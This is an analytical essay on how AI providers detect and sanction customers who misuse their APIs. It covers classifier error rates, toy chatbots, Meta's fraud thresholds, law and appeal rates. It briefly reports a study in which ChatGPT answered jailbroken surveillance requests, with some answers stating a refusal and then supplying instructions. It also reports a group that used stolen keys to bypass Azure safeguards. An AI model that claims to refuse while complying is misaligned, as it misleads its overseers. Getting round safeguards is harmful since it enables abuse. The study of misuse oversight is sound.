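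The 0.05% is an upper limit on the false-positive rate. Even if every flag was wrong, the system flagged only about 1 in 2,000 legitimate requests. The researchers did not report how many of the flagged requests were really dangerous, so the actual rate is unknown. In the earlier example of 1,000,000 requests and 100 violations, a system that flagged 500 requests and caught 95 violations would have a precision of 19%. Serious requests for help with chemical or biological weapons are probably much rarer than 1 in 10,000, so the true precision may be far lower.

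The new system of Cunningham and colleagues had a flag rate of 0.05%, about a third lower than the 0.073% they measured when they tested the previous generation of classifiers. Their comparison with the 0.38% from a year earlier suggests a larger fall in interruptions, of almost 90%. The new system needed only 3.5% as much computation as the previous one, a much larger reduction than the one-third drop in flags.

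An average false positive rate also doesn't show which businesses are most affected. The researchers found that the first-stage calculation, when used alone, flagged more harmless scientific requests than the separate classifiers did. A company that sells laboratory chemicals could therefore see many more interruptions than one that writes birthday cards, even if both use the same model.

Anthropic measured Fable 5's rate of up to 5% by session, so it isn't directly comparable to the 0.05% rate, which is measured by request. If a classifier flagged 0.1% of requests at random, a session of 50 requests would have nearly a 5% chance of at least one flag. Fable 5's safeguards also cover cybersecurity, which comes up often in ordinary programming. Anthropic said it had tuned them conservatively and that they would sometimes catch harmless requests. A deployer would still notice the effect, because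 a long coding task might continue on a weaker model.

The EU's Digital Services Act requires most online services that moderate content to publish indicators of the accuracy of their automated moderation and its possible error rate. Anthropic's report for May to December 2025 covers only certain features of Claude.ai, so it leaves out deployers' API traffic. Reported accuracy also depends on the indicator, since a service that reports how many of its automated decisions survive appeal will count a wrongful removal as accurate if the user never contests it.

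### Harm that depends on the context

The recall figures in the table are for biological and chemical dangers, where the text itself is usually the problem. Detailed instructions for making a nerve agent, for example, are dangerous whoever receives them. But whether a customer has broken many of the other rules in a usage policy depends on how the answer is used, which the provider can't see.

Suppose 1,000 businesses send requests about changing a patient's dose. In 950 of them, a qualified person reviews the answer before the patient sees it, as Anthropic requires, and in the other 50 nobody does. A classifier that flags all 1,000 catches all 50 violators but also flags the 950 businesses that comply, so its precision is 5%. If the requests look alike, no classifier can do better, because the text doesn't show whether anyone reviews the answers. To find out, the provider has to ask the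 businesses or examine their products.

In *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant*, Hussain (2026) tested how ChatGPT responds to requests for help with surveillance. Between March and May 2026, it gave substantial guidance for 33 of 55 plain requests and 40 of another 55 that used jailbreak techniques. Some of the requests could have been ordinary technical work, such as building a facial recognition system for several cameras.

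These results come from prompts chosen to cover many kinds of surveillance and sent through ChatGPT's public website. They do not measure how often OpenAI detects misuse, because OpenAI might flag an account after the model has answered. The study does suggest that refusals are a poor signal for monitoring, because some answers stated a refusal and then supplied instructions or working code. A provider that counted those answers as refusals would miss what the user received.

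OpenAI has caught at least one surveillance project. In February 2025, Hussain recounts, it banned accounts that it linked to China and that had used ChatGPT to debug a social media monitoring tool meant to identify human rights demonstrations and send the findings to Chinese authorities. The debugging alone would probably have looked like ordinary programming, but the users had also asked ChatGPT for promotional material describing where the findings would go, which revealed the tool's purpose.

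Some deployers' system prompts reveal how they use the model. A provider could, for example, search for prompts that tell the model to speak as a teddy bear to five-year-olds, then check whether those companies follow its rules on minors.

Model training may prevent some context-dependent harm before anyone has to detect it. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra responds more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol when the danger comes from the wider context instead of an explicit request, but its overview doesn't quantify the improvement. Measuring how well a provider detects unlicensed medical advice, or chatbots that don't disclose that they are AI, would be harder still, because someone would first have to examine deployers' products to establish how many break those rules.

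### Why caught cases give no detection rate

Providers also publish threat reports on misuse they have found and stopped. In November 2025 Anthropic reported an espionage campaign in which attackers had used its coding tool, Claude Code, against about 30 organisations. It attributed the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group and said a small number of the intrusions had succeeded. In January 2025 Google reported that state-backed groups from more than 20 countries had used Gemini, mostly to work faster on familiar tasks such as research and writing code.

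Microsoft found misuse that involved deployers more directly. In December 2024 it sued a group that had used API keys stolen from Microsoft customers to bypass the safeguards on its Azure OpenAI Service and create harmful images.

These cases show that monitoring can find sophisticated groups, sometimes after they have done damage, but not how many it misses. A provider that reports 10 campaigns may have caught 10 out of 11 or 10 out of 1,000. If it reports 20 the next year, misuse may have doubled, its detection may have improved, or other companies may have sent it more tips. Threat reports also favor striking cases such as spying, so they contain less about routine violations such as a tutoring app with no age checks.

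To estimate recall on real traffic, a provider could have people read a random sample of the requests that its software did not flag. This takes a lot of work when violations are rare. In the example with 95% recall, only five of the roughly 995,000 unflagged requests are violations, so a reviewer would have to read about 200,000 requests to expect to find one.

A provider can open test accounts that break its rules and count how many violations its systems catch, which takes less work than searching for violations in requests from all accounts. But this measures only the violations its testers think of, and OpenAI found early on that real misuse often differed from what it had feared. A sensible program would use test accounts for known dangers and also read samples from the riskiest groups of accounts, where a reviewer might find a violation after reading hundreds of requests instead of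 hundreds of thousands.

### Anthropic's pause over its filters

By November 2026, Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve its misuse classifiers. Its chief executive wrote in an essay, Amodei (2026), *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, that the classifiers were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require", as quoted by Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*. The pause pushed back some launches and is separate from the delay of at least six weeks in training Anthropic's next model, which Amodei announced in the same essay.

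The quoted passage sets no target for recall or false positives, so outsiders can't tell how far the classifiers fall short. Anthropic could catch more misuse immediately by lowering the classifiers' thresholds, but that would also interrupt more legitimate work, and Fable 5's safeguards were already interrupting up to one session in 20 when it launched. To catch more misuse without interrupting more legitimate work, Anthropic needs classifiers that are better at distinguishing between them. Deployers can keep using the models already on sale during the pause, so it does nothing about misuse of those models that the current classifiers miss.

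## When providers act against a paying customer

After a reviewer concludes that a deployer has probably broken the rules, the provider still has to decide what to do. The evidence is rarely conclusive, the deployer is a paying customer, and suspending it stops its product for every end user, including the honest ones. Providers publish little about how they make this decision. Outsiders rely mostly on press reports of a few cases and on internal documents about how Meta, the owner of Facebook, treated advertisers it suspected of fraud.

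### How certain a provider has to be

The contracts don't require providers to be very certain before they act against a customer. Anthropic and Google may suspend a deployer on a reasonable belief that it has broken the rules. OpenAI warns in its current usage policies that people who break them may lose access or "experience other penalties". In practice, how sure a provider wants to be depends on what it would lose by being wrong.

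Suppose a provider believes with probability p that an account is a violator. Let H be the value the provider places on the harm prevented by suspending a violator, and C the value it places on the damage done by suspending an innocent business. Suspension is worthwhile if pH > (1 − p)C, or equivalently if p > C / (C + H). If H and C are equal, the threshold is 50%.

The provider also loses the customer's fees, R, whether or not the customer is guilty. This raises the threshold to (C + R) / (C + H). If H and C are both $10,000 and the customer pays $6,000 a year, the provider has to be 80% sure of the customer's guilt before acting. If the customer pays $10,000 or more, the provider would not act even if it were certain.

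Suppose a journalist calls, and leaving a guilty customer's account open would cost the provider another $40,000 in bad publicity. H rises to $50,000, and the threshold for the $6,000 customer drops to 27%, although the evidence against that customer hasn't changed.

These figures are invented, and a provider may never make such a calculation. It can also avoid the dilemma by choosing a smaller sanction, such as asking a deployer to explain itself, giving it a week to fix a fault or blocking one end user. These steps do little damage if the suspicion is wrong, so weaker evidence can justify them. They suit an honest deployer with weak safeguards, but a seller of forbidden essays would use the week to rewrite its system prompt.

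### Six cases that became public

The table lists six customers whose conduct, or alleged conduct, became public. The delay runs from the first detailed public report to the sanction.

| Customer and supplier | Who found the problem | What the supplier could see | Delay | Sanction | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delphi, a chatbot startup (OpenAI, January 2024) | Journalists | API requests | Days | Account suspended | Delphi took the chatbot down |
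| An engineer with a voice-controlled rifle (OpenAI, January 2025) | OpenAI, by its own account | API requests, and public videos | Unknown | Access cut off | Unknown |
| OpenAI, as a user of Claude (Anthropic, mid-2025) | Apparently Anthropic | API requests | No earlier public report | Most access withdrawn | OpenAI objected |
| Unit 8200, Israeli military intelligence (Microsoft, September 2025) | Journalists | Its own business records, but not the unit's files | Seven weeks | Some storage and AI services disabled | The unit had already moved its data |
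| FoloToy, a Singapore toymaker (OpenAI, November 2025) | PIRG | Requests from toys set to use its models | About a day | Access suspended | Toys back on sale, with disputed claims about the model |
| Alilo, a Shenzhen toymaker (OpenAI, December 2025) | PIRG | No account in Alilo's name | No known sanction | None known | OpenAI said it was investigating |

Delphi built a chatbot that imitated Dean Phillips, then a candidate for US president, for a political group that supported him. OpenAI, whose policies forbade campaigning and impersonating people without their consent, suspended Delphi within days of a *Washington Post* report on the bot. In another case, an engineer connected OpenAI's voice technology to a motorised rifle that obeyed spoken commands. OpenAI told *Futurism* that it had identified the violation before the site asked about it, but videos of the rifle had already spread widely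 online.

Anthropic's own commercial interests were at stake when it limited OpenAI's access to Claude to benchmarking and safety tests. It accused OpenAI's staff of breaching its terms, which forbid using Claude to build competing products. OpenAI told *Wired* that evaluating rivals' models was standard in the industry. It is easier for a provider to give up a competitor's fees than an ordinary customer's, because the competitor's violation threatens the provider's sales.

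### FoloToy's bear

On November 13, 2025, the consumer group PIRG reported that Kumma, FoloToy's $99 talking bear, had discussed sexual fetishes with testers. Kumma ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o. FoloToy withdrew the bear and its other AI toys, and PIRG announced on November 14 that OpenAI had suspended the company, according to CNN's *Sales of AI-enabled teddy bear suspended* (2025).

In NPR's *Ahead of the holidays, consumer and child advocacy groups warn against AI toys* (2025), an OpenAI spokesperson said that the company's rules "apply to every developer using our API, and we monitor and enforce them". But a consumer group noticed the AI toy bear before OpenAI did, which raises doubts about how well that monitoring works.

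OpenAI may have had innocent reasons for not detecting the toy's inappropriate conversations. The testers were adults who raised the subject of kink themselves, which few small children would do, so real conversations may have contained little for a classifier to flag. Much of the text would also have been acceptable in a product for adults. OpenAI may have had no stored conversations to search, if FoloToy had arranged the zero data retention that OpenAI requires for young children's data. Landymore reports in *Another AI-Powered Children's Toy Just Got Caught Having Wildly Inappropriate Conversations* that FoloToy told PIRG it used its own moderation system instead of OpenAI's filters.

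Some of Kumma's worst answers may not have come from OpenAI's model. Customers could choose which company's model powered the bear. In *OpenAI Restores GPT Access for Teddy Bear That Recommended Pills and Knives*, Landymore attributed the bear's advice on finding knives, pills and matches to a model from the French company Mistral. Other news reports linked the advice on matches to OpenAI's model.

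None of this explains why OpenAI hadn't looked into FoloToy itself. The company sold AI toys openly on its own website, and anyone who bought one could have run PIRG's test.

FoloToy resumed sales later that month, after what it called a full week of testing and improvements. Its customer portal offered two versions of GPT-5.1, and Landymore inferred that OpenAI had lifted the suspension, although neither company confirmed it. However, AFP's *Singapore AI teddy back on sale after recall over sex chat scare* reported that, according to FoloToy's website, Kumma used a chatbot from Coze, a platform owned by the Chinese company ByteDance.

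In December, FoloToy's chief executive, Larry Wang, told NBC News that the company ran partly on GPT-5, but OpenAI said that FoloToy was still banned (*AI kids' toys talk about sex*). The two companies still disagreed in March 2026, when FoloToy was advertising GPT-5.1 and OpenAI told PIRG that it had not restored FoloToy's access, Landymore reported.

OpenAI's repeated denials make it unlikely that it formally reinstated FoloToy. FoloToy may have exaggerated what its toys ran on, or it may have reached OpenAI's models through an account in another name. The public can't tell whether the ban worked, and a parent choosing a toy would have had only FoloToy's word for which model it used.

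### Alilo's rabbit

PIRG's next report, in December 2025, covered a talking rabbit that Alilo sold for children aged three and up. One conversation moved from the cartoon *Peppa Pig* to a list of sexual fetishes. Landymore reported that the rabbit took about 20 minutes to reach sexual topics, compared with ten for Kumma.

Alilo's packaging named ChatGPT as the technology inside. OpenAI told NBC News that Alilo was not a customer. OpenAI also said it was investigating and would act if Alilo was using its services against its terms. Alilo said it was reviewing PIRG's findings.

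OpenAI's answer leaves several possibilities open. Alilo may have put the model's name on the box without using the model. It may have run one of the models that OpenAI releases for anyone to download, which OpenAI cannot switch off. Or its requests may have reached OpenAI through a contractor, a reseller or a cloud host, under an account that didn't mention Alilo. If a contractor held the account, OpenAI would have had to decide whether to cut off the contractor and all its other clients.

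A provider could narrow this down by buying the toy. An employee could say a sentence to the rabbit that no child would say, then search the provider's recent logs for it. A match would identify the account. Finding no match would be weaker evidence, because the traffic might come through a cloud host or from a customer with zero data retention. The test would take an afternoon and cost $85 for the rabbit.

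### Microsoft and the Israeli military unit

Microsoft took longer to act, against a much larger customer. On August 6, 2025, the *Guardian* reported that Israel's Unit 8200 was using Azure, Microsoft's cloud, to store recordings of Palestinians' phone calls collected through mass surveillance. Microsoft's standard terms prohibit using its technology for mass surveillance of civilians. The company announced a review on August 15, and on September 25 its president, Brad Smith, told staff that it had disabled some of the unit's cloud storage and AI services.

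Smith explained in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* that Microsoft had examined its own financial statements, internal documents and messages without opening the unit's files. It found evidence of the unit's use of AI services and of storage in the Netherlands, which supported parts of the *Guardian*'s account. Smith thanked the newspaper, whose sources had information that Microsoft could not access because of its privacy commitments to customers.

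Microsoft had those business records before the article appeared, but a storage bill doesn't show what a customer is storing. The records became incriminating only after someone described the recordings. The Associated Press had reported on the Israeli military's use of Microsoft's products that February, according to The New Arab, and in May Microsoft said an earlier review had found no evidence that its technology had harmed people in Gaza.

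The seven-week delay gave the unit time to leave. It appears to have moved the recordings out of the Netherlands within days of the article, according to a *Guardian* extract in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Microsoft terminates IDF's access to technology used to operate mass surveillance system*. Intelligence sources told the newspaper that the unit planned to move the recordings to Amazon's cloud. Neither Amazon nor the Israeli military answered the newspaper's request for comment. To act faster, Microsoft would have had to cut off a military customer based on a newspaper's anonymous sources.

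Microsoft was also under pressure from its own staff. The New Arab reported that a dozen employees had lost their jobs or been arrested after protests over the company's work with Israel. Microsoft limited the sanction to particular subscriptions and continued its cybersecurity work for Israel. A government can retaliate against a supplier, as the US Defense Department did against Anthropic.

In June 2026, after completing its review, Microsoft announced stricter human rights checks on defense and security customers worldwide and new channels for employees to report concerns, according to *אחרי הסערה סביב צה"ל ו-8200* (אדלסון, 2026), an article on the Israeli news site ynet. Such reporting channels could help where a company has promised not to read customer content, because engineers and salespeople may learn what a customer is doing without opening its files.

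### How many cases began with monitoring

Journalists or campaigners found four of the six cases. OpenAI says it discovered the rifle case on its own, and Anthropic apparently discovered OpenAI's use of Claude, but neither company has shown that abuse monitoring first alerted it. So none of the six cases shows that a provider noticed a deployer's misuse in its traffic and then suspended it.

Monitoring may lead to suspensions that never become public. A provider that closes an essay seller's account has little reason to announce it, and the seller has even less. Reporters learn about toys that anyone can buy and military projects that insiders leak, so news coverage overrepresents cases that embarrass providers. The providers' own threat reports have the opposite bias, because companies choose which successes to publish.

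Providers could publish how many API businesses they sanction and what prompted each investigation, but percentages in those reports could still mislead readers. Meta said it had proactively detected and disabled more than 99% of the violating ad accounts associated with its resellers, according to *Former Meta integrity chief says new report reveals 'disappointing' ad fraud epidemic* (Lazarus, 2025). That figure covers only accounts that Meta knew were breaking its rules. If 10,000 accounts were breaking the rules and Meta had found 1,000 of them, 990 through its own systems, it could report 99% while missing 9,000 accounts.

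### How Meta weighed fraud against revenue

The most detailed account of how a large company makes these decisions comes from internal Meta documents that Reuters described in late 2025, in articles that The Pulitzer Prizes reproduced. Meta banned an advertiser only if its automated systems were at least 95% certain of fraud. Under the simple formula above, before counting lost fees, a 95% threshold implies that a wrongful ban is 19 times as bad as leaving a fraudster in business. Counting lost fees would lower that ratio.

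Advertisers compete in auctions on Meta's platforms, and Meta used "penalty bids" to make suspected fraudsters below the threshold pay more to win. Meta spokesman Andy Stone said the aim was to make suspicious advertisers less competitive, and that tests showed fewer scam reports and slightly lower overall ad revenue.

The penalty has some merit when the evidence is uncertain, since an innocent advertiser pays extra instead of losing its account. But a scammer who can afford the higher price stays in business, and Meta earns more from each ad it sells them. Meta used the penalty even where it had strong evidence. Beijing Tengze was the large advertiser with the nonexistent address. Meta found that more than half of the company's ads broke its rules on deception, and responded by raising the company's prices. Meta told Reuters that it later cut ties with the company.

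Meta gave large advertisers more chances than small ones. A small advertiser had to collect at least eight flags for promoting financial fraud before Meta blocked it, while some "High Value Accounts" could collect more than 500 strikes and stay open. In the first half of 2025, the team that vetted suspicious advertisers could not take action that would cost Meta more than 0.15% of its revenue, or about $135 million. Legitimate ads blocked by mistake counted toward that limit, so each mistake left the team less room to block fraud. Meta spokesman Andy Stone said the figure came from a revenue projection and was not a hard limit.

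Meta was then earning about $3.5 billion every six months from scam ads that it considered a higher legal risk. If the limit was binding, the team could have given up less than 4% of that revenue.

Meta's share of Chinese advertising revenue from banned ads fell when it spent more on enforcement and rose again after it cut back. In 2024 it estimated that ads for scams, illegal gambling, pornography and other banned content produced 19% of its advertising revenue from China. A dedicated team cut this to 9% in the second half of the year. Meta then disbanded the team and lifted a freeze on new Chinese advertising agencies, and by mid-2025 the share had risen to about 16%.

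The team's methods evidently worked, at least for a few months. Based on Meta's 2024 Chinese revenue of $18.4 billion, the ten-point reduction meant losing about $1.8 billion a year from banned ads, which suggests why it was hard to sustain. According to one document, Meta asked the team to pause after a change of strategy and "follow-up from Zuck", its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg. Stone said that the team was always temporary, that Zuckerberg had not ordered its closure, and that he had told staff to redouble their efforts worldwide.

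In May 2025, Meta's staff found 800 Chinese advertising accounts that had produced $28 million in rule-breaking ads in a month. Partner agencies with special protection from automatic removal controlled the accounts behind more than three quarters of the spending. When one employee asked if Meta would punish those agencies, another answered that "the revenue impact is too high". After checking that colleagues in charge of ad growth had no objection, the team proposed closing only accounts responsible for $2.8 million of the monthly total. Meta said that these numbers were not final and that it removed many dozens of accounts.

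Besides revenue, gaps in Meta's written policies were an obstacle. When police in Singapore sent Meta 146 examples of scams, its staff found that only 23%, or about 34, broke those policies. The rest violated "the spirit of the policy, but not the letter", and included fake concert tickets and job ads from people posing as large technology companies. A more accurate classifier wouldn't have helped with these, because the rules it enforced didn't cover them.

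Outside attention sometimes led Meta to remove advertisers when internal warnings had not. A Meta employee circulated a weekly report naming the "Scammiest Scammer", the advertiser with the most user complaints. Reuters checked five accounts from one report and found two still running more than six months later. Meta removed both after Reuters asked about them.

Stone said the documents gave a selective view of the company's work. He called Meta's estimate that 10.1% of its 2024 revenue came from scams and other banned ads "rough and overly-inclusive", but gave no corrected figure. He also said that user reports of scam ads had fallen 58% in 18 months. The drop reflects a real improvement if users were still reporting scams as readily as before. But staff estimated in 2023 that Meta was ignoring or wrongly rejecting 96% of valid reports about fraudulent messages, which could have discouraged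 some users from reporting.

### Which incentives AI providers share

An AI provider also keeps the fees from a customer that breaks its rules, while other people suffer most of the harm. Its sales staff will know which accounts are large, and somebody will have to explain the lost revenue after a suspension. The biggest customers can bargain over the rules too, as the banks did over data retention. Providers are probably more patient with a deployer that spends $5 million a month than with one that spends $500.

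Intermediaries weaken enforcement for both Meta and model providers. Meta's partner agencies often stood between it and the real advertiser, much as a cloud host or contractor may stand between a model provider and a deployer. Rob Leathern, who used to lead Meta's business integrity work, told Lazarus that Meta could measure the violation rate of each partner's clients and drop the worst ones. A model provider could do the same with its resellers, but only if it could see enough of their traffic to calculate the rates.

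AI providers probably have less financial incentive than Meta to tolerate violators. Meta estimated that banned ads produced a tenth of its revenue, and there is no evidence that forbidden uses of an API earn providers a comparable share. Each model answer also uses expensive computing power, while showing one more ad costs Meta almost nothing. If an impostor pays with a stolen card, the provider has to absorb that computing cost. A serious cyberattack or a weapon built with a provider's help could also cost the provider far more than the customer ever paid.

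On the other hand, suspending a deployer does more damage than rejecting an ad. If a provider suspends the homework company, 50,000 pupils lose their tutor that evening, and the company may fail within a week. The provider therefore has good reason to demand strong evidence first. Penalty pricing is also less useful here, because a customer who pays more can still do the same harm. Providers already respond to flags with weaker models and stricter refusals, which reduce the harm directly.

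AI providers also hear fewer complaints than social media companies do. People who fall for a scam on Facebook know where they saw it, but a parent whose child has a talking toy rabbit may not know which company's model it uses. The parent will complain to the toymaker or the shop, and the provider may not hear about the problem until the consumer group PIRG publishes a report.

### What the law requires providers to do about customers

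Banks must monitor their customers, but neither the EU's AI Act nor US federal law gives model providers a similar general duty. US sanctions law does forbid them from serving certain people and countries. Most other legal pressure is indirect, and Meta's internal documents suggest that such pressure works only if the likely penalty is large. Meta expected fines of up to $1 billion for scam ads, far less than the roughly $7 billion a year it earned from the riskiest of them. According to one document, its leaders decided to act only when regulation was imminent. Andy Stone, a Meta spokesman, denied that this was company policy.

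The AI Act requires companies that supply general-purpose models to give businesses building on them technical documentation, including the acceptable-use policy. It leaves the content of the policy mostly to the company and does not require the company to audit those businesses. The makers of the most capable models must also assess and reduce large-scale risks from the model's use, and report serious incidents to the authorities. This gives them a legal reason to look for customers developing weapons or attacking infrastructure, but little reason to look for minor violations, such as a toy that speaks rudely. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher.

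Most of the Act's rules for high-risk uses, such as ranking job applicants, fall on the business that sells the finished system and the employer that uses it. The company that supplies the model must agree in writing to give the seller the information and technical help it needs to comply. The Act leaves supervision of the résumé-ranking company to public authorities. An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed the rules for this kind of system until December 2, 2027, according to *The National Law Review*.

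The US FTC can act against unfair or deceptive business practices. In October 2026 it confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible consumer protection violations. CBS News reported that it sought documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. The inquiry creates no new duty to police deployers, but a company that tells the public it monitors every developer using its API may have to show that it does. An inquiry could also end in a settlement that imposes specific duties, as in 2019, when the FTC required Facebook to check outside developers every year.

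Campaigners had already asked the FTC to consider what deployers do. The privacy group EPIC (2024) filed a complaint against OpenAI that covered products other companies had built on its API, including in financial services and real estate. In March 2026, senators urged the FTC to act against deceptive marketing of AI toys and to investigate violations of the children's privacy law, COPPA (Office of Senator Gillibrand, 2026). They wanted the FTC to target companies that market or sell the toys, which would put pressure on FoloToy before OpenAI.

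COPPA could discourage a provider from asking whether a customer's product is for children. Its rules can cover an outside service that has actual knowledge that it is collecting personal information directly from users of a children's product. A model provider can argue that it collects nothing directly, because the toymaker's server sends the requests. But a provider worried about losing that argument may prefer not to know who the product is for. Requiring providers to ask every customer would remove the advantage of not knowing.

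Three proposals in Congress would go further in regulating frontier models, but they focus more on models than on customers. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could evaluate models and block dangerous ones, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), a comparison in the AI policy publication Transformer. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards, while Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. As Transformer describes them, neither bill would require a provider to investigate a toymaker or an essay seller, although a regulator might ask about misuse controls before approving a model.

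The third proposal, a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. If a deployer's coding agent broke into a stranger's computers without anyone telling it to, the stranger might be able to sue the model's developer. The developer would have a financial reason to check which customers give its agents broad access and weak supervision. A break-in that the deployer ordered would be a different case, because the action would be intended.

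## Bans, appeals and wrongful bans

A provider can act against a deployer by sending a warning, closing the account permanently, or taking a step in between. OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon all describe steps milder than a permanent ban, but each can skip them. A business that thinks its ban was a mistake usually has to appeal to the company that imposed it, and published figures suggest that few succeed.

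### From a warning to termination

A warning harms an honest deployer less than any other sanction. OpenAI sends warnings for problems such as spam, misused API keys and attempts to bypass safeguards. It sometimes sets a deadline for fixing them, and may close the account if the problem continues. Customers can appeal a warning, which is worth doing because OpenAI considers past violations when it chooses a sanction, according to its *Transparency & content moderation*.

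Anthropic bases its warnings to API customers on violations across the whole account. The homework company could therefore get a warning because a few dozen pupils each sent a few forbidden requests.

Other providers may ask for an explanation. AWS asks by email, so a startup that registered with a former employee's address could lose its service for not answering a request it never saw. Microsoft emails customers once it has confirmed a certain level of abuse. Customers can typically explain or fix the problem and take steps to prevent a recurrence, unless the abuse is severe or keeps happening. The fixes suggested in *Tracking ID Q_3X-BQ0 and Incident ID 690203503*, an unofficial copy of a Microsoft support thread, included screening users' prompts with a separate service and removing technical details from the system instructions.

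Providers can also restrict part of a customer's access. OpenAI's 2025 services agreement lets it limit the service instead of suspending it, which could mean accepting fewer requests per minute. AWS can remove a customer's access to one model on Bedrock and leave the others available. This does less harm to a customer wrongly judged to have broken the rules, but a real violator can continue with another model.

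Some blocks are temporary, and customers may discover them through an error message. In May 2026, a customer asked about such a block on Microsoft's support forum, and Varshney (2026), a moderator, replied that the abuse detection system had blocked the customer's access to OpenAI's models on Azure. Repeated or very frequent requests can cause such a block, as can activity that triggers safety checks. Legitimate use could therefore cause one too. For example, a tutoring app would send requests at an unusual rate on the night before a national exam.

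The contracts protect customers better against termination than against suspension. Under both Anthropic's commercial terms and OpenAI's 2025 agreement, a customer has 30 days to fix a material breach before the provider can end the contract over it. Neither guarantees any time to fix a problem before a suspension. Both companies promise reasonable efforts to restore access once the customer has resolved the problem, but neither limits how long a suspension can last. A customer's product could therefore be offline during the 30 days it has to fix a breach. If OpenAI terminates the agreement, any unpaid part of the customer's minimum spending commitment becomes due immediately.

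OpenAI's customers appeal through a link in the notice, and can add evidence such as the dates when they think someone else used their account. Anthropic's users have to log in with the banned account to find the appeal form, and its support page says replies are slower than normal. AWS's page on abuse detection refers customers with questions to their account team or AWS Support, and doesn't describe a separate appeal process.

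A customer that loses its appeal can go to arbitration, but must first try to settle the dispute informally, for 45 days with Anthropic or 60 with OpenAI. A startup with one product could go out of business in that time. Anthropic's terms let a customer ask a court to order the company to restore access, but that costs money too.

### How many bans Anthropic reverses

Anthropic publishes half-yearly counts of banned accounts, appeals and successful appeals. It reported 1.1 million bans for the second half of 2024 (Anthropic, 2025) and 11.4 million for the first half of 2026 (Anthropic, 2026). Figures for the periods in between come from the same two sources. The last two columns are calculated from the rounded counts.

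| Period | Accounts banned | Appeals | Bans reversed | Appeals per 100 bans | Overturn rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 3.3 | 4.2% |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 5.1 | 2.9% |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.6 | 3.3% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 3.5 | 10.6% |

Between the last two periods, bans and appeals both rose almost eightfold, while reversals rose about 25-fold. Anthropic does not explain any of these increases. The higher reversal rate could mean Anthropic made more mistakes, or that its reviewers became more willing to correct them.

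Many of the bans may be unrelated to what people asked Claude to do. Anthropic's 2025 pages mention only violations of its usage policy, but its 2026 pages add violations of its terms of service and its rules on supported countries. Anthropic already used the broader description for its late 2025 figures, so it doesn't explain the jump that followed.

Anthropic's ban figures don't separate businesses from consumers either, so a company whose product has thousands of users may count the same as one person with a free account. It is also unclear whether suspending a company with 60 users counts as one ban or 60. The table therefore can't show how often Anthropic bans deployers, let alone how often it does so by mistake.

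Unanswered appeals could also distort the overturn rate. Anthropic doesn't say how many appeals were still undecided at the end of June 2026. If 100,000 were, Anthropic reversed 42,000 of the 298,000 appeals it had decided, or about 14%.

### Overturn rates at Apple and in the EU

Apple's figures are the closest comparison, because the sanctioned accounts belong to developers. In 2025 Apple terminated 193,035 developer accounts and removed 166,899 apps from its store. Developers appealed about 5% of the terminations and 16% of the removals. Apple's *App Store annual report on P2B internal complaint-handling system* covers a much smaller set of cases, the complaints that businesses made under an EU regulation on online intermediaries.

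In the EU, people can also take a dispute with a social media platform to an independent body, whose decisions aren't binding on the platform. The table includes results from one such body, Appeals Centre Europe (*Transparency Report*, 2026), and from the platforms' own internal reviews (European Commission, *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions*, 2026).

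| Decisions appealed | Reviewer | Number | Overturned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apple's developer terminations, 2025 | Apple | 10,127 | 499 (4.9%) |
| Apple's app removals, 2025 | Apple | 26,305 | 423 (1.6%) |
| EU business complaints to Apple, July 2024–July 2025 | Apple | 48 | 5 (10%) |
| Platforms' decisions on users' content and accounts in the EU, over about two years | The platforms | 165 million | 30% |
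| Platforms' account suspensions, April 2025–March 2026 | Appeals Centre Europe | Fewer than 150 | 35% |
| All platform decisions it could examine, same period | Appeals Centre Europe | About 2,900 | 59% |

Apple says its overturn rates are low because most developers who appeal had lost their accounts or apps for fraud or illegal activity. This is plausible, since Apple cited fraud in all but 333 of the terminations. But Apple judges the appeals against its own findings of fraud, so a low overturn rate can't confirm that those findings were correct.

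A reversal doesn't always mean the original decision was wrong. Apple reversed its decision in 22 of the 211 EU business complaints it received in the five years to July 2025. According to Apple's descriptions, roughly two-thirds of those reversals came after the developer fixed the problem or presented a plan to fix it. In other cases, an investigation found evidence in the developer's favor. AI providers would probably see a similar mix, since some deployers that appeal will have fixed their safeguards in the meantime.

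The EU's high rates come mostly from disputes about posts. These include many complaints that a platform had left up a harmful post, and Appeals Centre Europe sided with the user in 63% of those. Account suspensions are more like API bans. More than 5,000 suspension disputes fell within the body's scope, but in the vast majority the platform didn't supply the content behind the ban, so the body couldn't examine it and usually decided for the user by default. Default decisions, made without seeing the evidence, were 72% of all the body's decisions. Counting them, users won 88% of their cases.

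A deployer can't take an API ban to Appeals Centre Europe, which covers six social media platforms. A similar body for API customers would have the same difficulty getting evidence, because it would need the deployer's requests and, under zero data retention, the provider may have none to send. It would also have to work faster. Appeals Centre Europe took 65 days on average, and a homework company might not survive a suspension that long.

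### Why an overturn rate isn't an error rate

Suppose a provider bans 1,000 businesses, 40 appeal, and four get their accounts back. The overturn rate is 10%, but that doesn't show how many of the 1,000 bans were wrongful.

| What happens | Wrongful bans | Innocent businesses that appeal | Restored | Still wrongly banned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most innocent businesses appeal, and reviewers recognise them | 5 | 4 | 4 | 1 |
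| Few innocent businesses appeal, and reviewers recognise them | 100 | 4 | 4 | 96 |
| Only innocent businesses appeal, and reviewers mostly repeat the original mistake | 400 | 40 | 4 | 396 |

The share of wrongful bans is 0.5% in the first row, 10% in the second and 40% in the third. An outsider who knew only the numbers of bans, appeals and reversals couldn't tell which row described the provider.

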